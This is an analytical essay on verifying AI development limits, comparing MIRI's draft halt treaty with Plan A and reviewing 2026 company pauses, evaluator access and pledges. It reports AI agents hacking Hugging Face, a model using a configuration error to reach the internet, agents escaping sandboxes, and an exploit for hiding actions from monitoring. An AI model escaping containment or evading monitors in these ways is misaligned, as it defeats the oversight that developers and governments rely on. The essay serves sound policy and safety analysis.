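Much depends on whether the parties are trying to limit spending or the exposure of secrets. Wiesner limited the exposure of Soviet secrets by choosing where the extra visits would take place, and he was willing to give up the automatic seismic stations because they added little. With AI, spending more can sometimes give the same protection. Letting each government supply its own cluster to re-run the same work costs more than sharing one, but neither has to trust a machine that the other built. If that makes it safe to grant more access, the more expensive check may be the one both sides can accept.

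## Two draft US–China agreements: a halt and a monitored slowdown

Two detailed proposals for a US–China agreement would go beyond declaring training runs and restrict AI development itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would let AI keep advancing under joint supervision. Both are meant to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task.

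Neither proposal has government backing. Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that there is no political will for their treaty. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. But both are specific enough to test against what inspectors can detect and what would deter a government from cheating.

### What the halt would forbid

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the reference threshold. It also bans adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to any model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would allow people to keep using these models.

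Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. They set the ceiling low partly because better algorithms will make future models of the same size more capable.

Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The owner would have to submit the code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute before starting. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing at the data centre, and either country could refuse. Developers could use only methods on an approved list.

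Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, but they would see far more than the "match" or "no match" result from a trusted cluster. For example, a Chinese inspector could examine an American developer's entire training code. The small models and approved methods that the draft allows are probably less sensitive than frontier work, so this exposure is easier to accept than it would be under the reference agreement.

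The draft also restricts research on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of training across unmonitored sites, because a limit on compute alone would soon become less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about two years, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model that had once needed 10²⁵ FLOP.

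Verifying a ban on research means monitoring people as well as machines. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to monitor many of them. They concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

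### Sixteen chips

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Governments would have 120 days to find these groups, register them and bring them into monitored facilities. They would list serial numbers in the register where possible and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the approval of a joint technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. The owner of a smaller group might have to move the chips to a larger building and use them remotely.

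This limit is far below what a search from outside can detect. Scher and colleagues themselves expect sites with fewer than 100 chips to be hard to detect. Such small sites matter more here than under the reference agreement. In a shipping container, 100 H100s would need eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but under ten months to reach 10²⁴.

The draft therefore has each government search its own territory, using sales records, compulsory reporting and the police, while foreign inspectors observe. Scher and colleagues recognise that a government could sabotage its own search. They rely on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites to reduce that risk.

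The low ceiling provides a margin for error. Anyone who slightly exceeds it gets a model much like those already in use. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need nearly ten months at 40 per cent utilisation to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors could miss small breaches for a while without either country gaining much, as long as the ban on research kept small runs from becoming much more productive.

### Inspectors, cameras and the power switch

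Monitoring at declared sites would be continuous. The draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, sensors for power, heat and network traffic, and re-running of declared work. Scher and colleagues compare this to monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals that reveal whether someone has opened a container or moved material. Inspectors could use similar seals on cabinets of idle chips. Resident inspectors also have a civilian precedent, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant.

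Under MIRI's draft, if the technical body decides that these methods cannot show what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. The reference agreement instead lets chips keep running while doubts about them are investigated.

Switched-off chips are easy to check because they draw almost no power and inspectors don't need to see any code. That makes the rule useful at military sites, where a government would least want to explain its work. But applying it to every chip could cost far more than the monitoring equipment, as the earlier estimates showed, and owners might wait years for better checks that let them switch the chips back on. Scher and colleagues think two to five more years is the most relevant estimate for developing chips that can be monitored securely from a distance.

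A cheaper intermediate step would be for the technical body to slow the links between chips, as the inference-only kit would. Existing AI services could then keep running while engineers developed better checks.

That option depends on existing models being safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. If a later model could automate AI research, inspectors would have to check what it was working on as well as whether anyone was training it. Scher and colleagues warn that this would take more invasive monitoring and might be impossible, which is one reason they oppose waiting.

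### Who can order an inspection

A country with credible information about an undeclared site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the order. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

But every member of the agreement's executive council must consent to an inspection. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The host must also approve the members of the inspection team. A government with something to hide could use these powers to delay or block a visit, although a refusal would look suspicious and might encourage the other side to act on its own intelligence.

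The limit of 20 could also be too low. The earlier example of a search with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate led to 104 to 304 inspections worldwide. If all the flagged sites were in the United States and China, clearing them at 40 visits a year would take about 2.6 to 7.6 years. Domestic authorities, whose work the other side doubts, would have to resolve most of the cases.

The deadlines for disputes are short by arms control standards. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A site with 10,000 H100s could still cross 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. The margin between that threshold and more dangerous models gives governments time to respond after a run has broken the rules.

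The response could begin with more monitoring, the surrender of hardware or sanctions. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI facilities, and it bars the parties from retaliating against such action if it is measured. That promise would be hard to rely on if the target were in a country with nuclear weapons.

### Leaving the halt or lifting it

The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, wording common in arms control treaties. During those months, it would have to destroy its monitored chips and chipmaking equipment or transfer them to a place the council approved. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

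A government that followed these rules would have no means of racing, so one that wanted to race would probably keep its chips and dare the others to respond. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. In the compliance condition, L could therefore be very large on paper but much smaller in practice. G would also be larger than under the reference agreement, as it would be under any outright ban.

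Changing the treaty would require the consent of every council member. The head of the technical body could adjust the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. A conference would review the agreement every three years.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need several years' record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), and experts would need to agree that their methods worked on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored development project. None of these conditions has a measurable test, and either government could keep the halt in place by refusing to agree that they had been met. The inspectorate could therefore last much longer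 than its founders intended.

Scher and colleagues considered stronger barriers to withdrawal but left them out of their draft agreement. For example, each country could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's chips. Chips could need repeated approval from several countries. Governments could place important data centres in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy them. Plan A makes such arrangements central.

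### How Plan A lets AI advance

Plan A begins much like the halt, with joint control over new chips, a search for existing ones and mutual inspections of licensed data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China hid 1.5 per cent of its 1.12 million H100-equivalents, it would have about 17,000 hidden, enough to cross MIRI's ceiling in under two days.

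Plan A can tolerate such a hidden stock of chips. It calculates that a covert project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and produce ever more capable successors at increasing speed. The supervised programme therefore has to achieve its aims before a secret one can catch up.

From the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would continue to train and sell models. The two governments would set a shared ceiling on the models' abilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause the increases at roughly the level of the most gifted humans and use large numbers of these AI systems to work on alignment. The systems would run in sealed data centres, and models from other companies and countries would monitor them for misbehaviour.

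Research would be public, nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A company in one country could therefore spot a worrying experiment in another.

National regulators would enforce the rules and challenge each other's decisions. In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. This could be very profitable, but it would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators consider the work acceptable, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to ban the work if the United States does too.

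Under Plan A, compute would keep growing, though more slowly after 2033. Forethought quotes figures from the plan's supplement that correspond to roughly fivefold growth each year from 2030 to 2033, then growth of between 26 and 100 per cent a year. It calculates that the world's stock of compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

The extra chips are meant to improve safety. Developers could improve AI by running larger models whose written reasoning people can follow, so they would have less need for efficient but opaque designs. But the chips would also make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. According to Forethought, Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

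### Data centres that a rival can destroy

To discourage either government from exploiting this, Plan A makes each country's computing depend on the other. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, while China's would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

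The arrangement is deliberately expensive. The initial verification hardware is expected to cost single-digit billions, which would be small compared with the cost of building nearly every large data centre abroad. Most of the construction cost is sunk, but the exposure to attack creates a tied-hands cost.

In principle, a threat this large can deter cheating even if its chance of success is small. Timely destruction would also take away the cheat's gains, so the compliance condition becomes (1 − p) × G < p × L, where p is now the chance that destruction follows a breach in time. In the earlier example, with G = 10 and L = 40, p had to exceed 20 per cent. If the exposed data centres raise L to 400, p only has to exceed 2.4 per cent. But a larger stock of chips also makes cheating more rewarding. If a faster intelligence explosion raises G to 400 as well, p must exceed 50 per cent.

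The chips would be destroyed only if the victim detected the breach in time, was able to destroy them and decided to do so. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success, p, the probability of destruction, would be about 34 per cent. That would easily deter a cheat who stood to gain 10, but not one who stood to gain 400.

Data centres are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The attacks damaged the buildings' structures and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Destroying almost all of a superpower's computing within hours would be harder than damaging three undefended commercial buildings, especially if the superpower had prepared to defend its data centres.

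Forethought expects that a country that broke the agreement might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, copy the new model elsewhere before the attack, or send troops to protect its data centres. It suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host data centres that a foreign power had promised to bomb.

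A third AI power would complicate matters. If Europe caught up and put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country alone could destroy all of Europe's computing power. Forethought warns that China and Europe could together start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

### Would the victim carry out the threat?

Forethought considers the decision to retaliate the weakest part of the plan. In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other would attack in return. With data centres, the same fear would protect a country that broke the agreement. China would be reluctant to punish an American breach because the United States would then destroy Chinese data centres.

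The victim would also have to accept a huge, immediate loss to prevent an uncertain danger. Plan A puts chip factories and robots in zones that the other country can easily destroy, because a country that cheated and kept them could soon rebuild. Forethought argues that by the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean wrecking most of the physical economy. It doubts that a later president would do this, particularly if public concern about AI had faded.

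China would have another reason to hesitate. Under Plan A, the United States would hold 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent. Each would also keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. If only the stored chips survived, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China instead of less than twice as much.

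That ratio also affects whether the plan invites a first strike. An American government that cared mainly about its lead over China might gain from mutual destruction even if China had kept its word. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, suggests that China might also trigger the destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

The incentive to strike first would be weaker here than in a nuclear arms race. A country that attacks enemy missiles first may destroy the weapons that would be used to retaliate. Destroying American data centres in Mongolia would leave American missiles untouched, so a surprise attack would not protect China's own sites in Canada. But both countries would still be tempted to build superintelligence first. Forethought points out that a government that suspected a secret project might start its own to avoid falling behind.

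The "continue" messages could make retaliation more believable, because withholding them need not destroy anything. A government could stop the messages for one site while inspectors investigated, then resume them once the dispute was settled. The other side would lose days of computing rather than see its economy ruined. The threat works only if the cheating side has not already disabled the lock. There is also a risk that a government might withhold the messages during an unrelated quarrel, as described earlier for expiring licences.

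### People still have to judge the evidence

A missile launch is a fairly clear event that radar stations can detect. According to the critique of Plan A, an approaching intelligence explosion would produce no comparable signal, so a government might have to choose between destruction and inaction on the advice of experts who disagreed. Each side would therefore trust the threat of destruction less as a response to cheating and worry more that the other would carry it out for some other reason.

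Better instruments would only partly solve the problem. A tap might prove that a data centre had run undeclared work without showing whether the work was a dangerous experiment, an engineer's mistake or a harmless job with missing paperwork. Detection matters even less in the 2031 episode, where everyone knows what the Chinese company did but the regulators disagree about whether it is safe.

A false alarm could lead to the destruction of the two countries' data centres even if neither had cheated. If the chance of this were 1 per cent each year, it would be almost 10 per cent over ten years.

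Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, because no president could back down. But it would also remove the person most likely to question a false alarm, and the two governments would have to trust an AI system's judgement before they had worked out how to make AI trustworthy.

The critic mainly objects that Plan A describes in detail how each side could ruin the other, but provides no procedure for settling disputes before that point. Plan A would ban practices that enough countries, weighted by "bargaining clout", considered unsafe. The critic argues that a government would want clearer rules before putting its economy at a rival's mercy. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author thinks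 open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation, even if governments had to muddle through the rest.

MIRI's draft is stronger on this point because its deadlines, inspections and graduated penalties give governments options between a complaint and an attack. But the two-country veto means that its procedures can also end in deadlock, leaving each side to rely on its own judgement.

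### Detection, permitted work and endings

| | MIRI's halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What checks must detect | Unapproved training above 10²² FLOP, unmonitored groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents, banned research | Models above the shared ceiling, use of banned algorithms, hidden projects large enough to catch up |
| What may continue | Use of existing models, small training runs, specialised AI that passes review | Frontier training below the ceiling, open research, growth in compute |
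| What a breach may cost | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, attack | Nearly all exposed data centres, and later factories and robots |
| How it ends | When both governments agree that it is safe, possibly after decades | Around 2040 in the scenario, when trusted AI takes over some government powers |

The halt requires inspectors to look for much smaller sites than Plan A does, and to police research as well as chips. Plan A lets them concentrate on big sites, but it requires a faster response to cheating because the time available to stop it shrinks as computing power grows.

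Plan A proposes a faster timetable, in the expectation that any agreement will break down eventually. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If a halt collapsed after decades with little progress on safety, the race would resume. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how long alignment will take. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that can last if five years prove too few.

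Plan A has the more radical ending. Once researchers were very confident that AI systems were aligned, governments would give those systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while elected leaders and other officials kept control of everyday policy. The AI systems would then prevent the breakdowns that inspectors had guarded against. Human inspectors might no longer be needed, but the power to enforce the agreement would pass to the AI systems rather than expire, and a later government might find that transfer harder to reverse than a treaty.

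Some people who share the plan's aims would reverse its treatment of chips and software. Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, since governments could add chips later but would struggle to destroy valuable ones. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter who worked on the scenario favours a similar approach and thinks heavy restrictions on compute alone could often buy 15 to 30 years. But better algorithms are easier to steal than data centres, and would help covert projects with few chips. One of Plan A's authors wrote in the same discussion that a much longer halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, might be even better than Plan A.

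### Privacy and the balance of power

Both proposals would give governments new powers over their own citizens. MIRI's draft would track researchers and restrict what they could publish. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these powers could be abused, but argue that an uncontrolled race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

Under Plan A, inspectors could read much of what people and companies ask AI systems to do. According to the critique, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run services that promise to keep no records, another 100 million could run with partial privacy protection, and up to 100 billion would have none. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private use. The trusted clusters and one-word reports described earlier could protect some of this information from the rival government,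 but a country's own authorities might insist on seeing it.

The two countries would also have to agree on who gained from the deal. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues that these concessions would attract Beijing but could make the agreement unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would appeal to Washington but could be unacceptable in Beijing. Forethought adds that if Plan A collapsed and neither side carried out its threat, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. The halt partly avoids this difficulty by freezing capabilities, but Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the halt's drawbacks.

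The chance of either agreement depends on how alarmed governments become. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, has changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, according to Lawfare. MIRI's team suggests building towards a treaty in stages, starting with hotlines, shared information about large data centres and trials of verification equipment. The US and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which resembles the proposed hotlines, but neither has offered to let the other inspect its chips.

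## Pauses, pledges and outside checks accepted in 2026

No government has backed either draft agreement, but AI developers have made smaller promises of restraint, several of which were tested in 2026. Anthropic made one of the oldest in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the promise.

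### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the danger thresholds in the old policy had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models become available before such trials end. Second, Anthropic had hoped governments would act as models became more capable, but American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. According to a RAND report it cited, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

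*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports two further arguments from the company. The first is that less careful developers could take the lead if Anthropic stopped while others continued. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Outsiders could not easily tell whether a model had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, so they could not easily catch a breach. Any promise that depends on the promiser's own judgement has this weakness. A compute threshold leaves less room for interpretation, since inspectors can count chips and hours, but it is a poorer guide to what a model can do.

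The promise had also been weaker than it looked, because from its second version the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0, Anthropic instead starts with weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. It keeps its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and publishes a risk report every three to six months.

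Two revisions followed in April, according to Anthropic's version log (2026). The first added a statement that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which creates no obligation. The second allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing the company, to request outside reviews of the risk reports, so someone other than management can ask for a check.

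The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, concedes that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. A reader replied in the post's LessWrong discussion that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

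This loss of trust was a tied-hands cost, but it was too small to make Anthropic keep the promise. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they think it better to drop a promise openly than to keep it on paper and ignore it. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but it does little to help a competitor or government that had relied on the promise.

### OpenAI's two pauses

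In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It allowed this use again fairly quickly, with restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued.

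On 7 August, OpenAI also said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it kept many Astra jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company told the White House it would delay the release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

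OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but still held back some smaller experiments. By then it had isolated its training systems more strictly, extended its monitoring and raised its standards for how models must behave in training. OpenAI wrote these requirements and decided for itself when it had met them.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. After repairing the flaws, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and its internal use of frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training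 after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this on 23 October.

Outsiders had few ways to confirm any of it. The White House knew about the Astra delay because OpenAI had told it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review concerned the safeguards, so it could not establish when training had stopped or restarted.

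OpenAI said the August measures came at "great cost" but gave no total. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the company spent $4 million to $15 million on compute just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The pauses could have cost more. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle, at the verification budget's rate of $22 per chip per day, would have cost $24 million over 11 days or $31 million over two weeks. OpenAI probably used many of the chips for other work, in which case the delay in releasing its models was the larger loss.

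The new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors. For every 100,000 H100s doing monitored work, the company would need another 20,000, costing about $160 million a year. OpenAI could reduce this expense by quietly monitoring less, whereas it can't recover money already spent on an investigation.

The equipment described in earlier sections could have confirmed parts of the pauses. A power meter would have shown little, because chips taken off training can serve customers instead. A network tap might have shown that the chips generating attempts for reinforcement learning had stopped receiving new weights. But in August, inspectors would also have needed to know which model each group of chips was working on, since OpenAI paused only some of its training.

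Logs of chip-hours would be easier to collect but less precise. Even with the 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen hope to reach, a developer with a million H100-equivalents could have hidden a run above the reference threshold during either pause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access during development matters. Outside evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier.

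Anthropic has gone further in keeping its pledge. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which the Singapore news channel CNA carried on 15 October. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

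Anthropic gives other outside evaluators a more limited role. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it, including compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Compute agreements could be verified in a similar way, with a trusted cluster that checks the sensitive data and reports only "match" or "no match". But METR's task at Anthropic is to assess risk, which does not require accounting for every chip.

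OpenAI took longer. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations. METR intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal tests of model behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

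OpenAI's terms for Apollo are stricter than those Anthropic gave METR. Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

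In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, called Altman's pledge an "overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms do not meet the pledge.

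That conclusion seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to their colleagues. The evaluators will still see far more than outsiders did in August. METR's access to OpenAI's largest run includes saved versions of the model and training records, the kind of material inspectors would need under Shavit's scheme. But METR is examining one agreed run rather than a random sample of all the company's chips, so it could find that OpenAI had described that run inaccurately but could not detect a second run elsewhere.

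Both companies also choose their evaluators, and Apollo's and Transluce's pilots end within months, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### The White House accord and the Illinois law

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their AI systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

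In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) judged the accord by the standard that the committee's own agreements must meet. CFIUS can impose conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security. By law, an agreement setting such conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

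The accord does badly on all four. To be effective, it would have to change what companies do, but it leaves their commercial reasons for pushing ahead in place. Compliance can't be verified because the accord says that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, and a company that adopted none could still claim to believe this. The accord sets no measurable limit for anyone to monitor, and nobody can enforce it in court. Its only firm commitment, worded as "will", is to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

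A clause that met the standard might require each company to report any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP within three days of its start, give an auditor the site's power and network records, and pay a fixed penalty for each omission. An inspector could then find that a company had broken the rule.

Even so, the accord has had some effect. Anthropic mentioned it when announcing METR's access, and OpenAI said that its embedded assessments supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord may have given the companies a public reason to do what they had already pledged. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. The accord may therefore also have given the company an easier standard to meet.

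Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Developers cannot withdraw from the law as they could from a pledge, and anyone can ask whether an audit took place. The law is therefore stronger than the accord on verification and monitoring. How well it restrains developers will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and how the state responds to bad results.

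The timing is a weakness for any limit on compute. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow more than fourfold between December 2026 and the start of 2028. A yearly audit is also slow, because a site with 10,000 H100s can complete a run above the reference threshold in a month. Auditors could find such a run in well-kept logs, but too late to stop it.

### A letter and a dialogue

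Employees of AI companies also made an appeal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories do not control training clusters, so they cannot bind their employers. But whistleblowing depends on employees like them, and a developer whose staff speak publicly about the pace of AI has more reason to fear that someone would report a secret training run.

The US–China dialogue and incident channel require even less of the two countries, and the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November remain undefined. Such contacts could help prevent a false alarm from becoming a crisis, but they would not reveal a training run that one side wanted to hide.

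### What each commitment costs to keep and to break

| Commitment | Cost of keeping it | Cost of breaking it | What compute measurements could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's former promise to pause | Falling behind rivals | Loss of trust | Whether training had stopped, but not whether a model was dangerous enough to require it |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and longer for the largest run | Embarrassment, if anyone found out | The stop and restart, if inspectors could tell which model was training |
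| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of frontier training and internal use | The same | The stop and restart, more easily because the pause was broader |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time, possible leaks and unwelcome findings | Public criticism by evaluators and former staff | That a declared run matches its records, but not that no other run exists |
| White House accord | Meetings, and audits on the companies' own terms | No legal penalty | Nothing, because it sets no limit on compute |
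| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit | Whatever the state imposes | Past training runs, if auditors receive the logs |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Possible friction with employers | The signatories' reputations | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue | Officials' time | No agreed penalty | Nothing |

OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence in the table that a developer will accept expensive restraint. Both were short and followed incidents that had already exposed the company to legal and political trouble. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Continuing to train with weak safeguards would also have been expensive, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for months if only a promise required it. Anthropic faced the prospect of such a pause and withdrew its promise in advance.

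### Limits that companies did not choose

Voters may slow AI development more than any of these commitments. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. It also cites an estimate that 41 per cent of planned capacity is in states that back a pause on new data centres. Investors had also become wary before the vote. The research firm Gartner expected the industry to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

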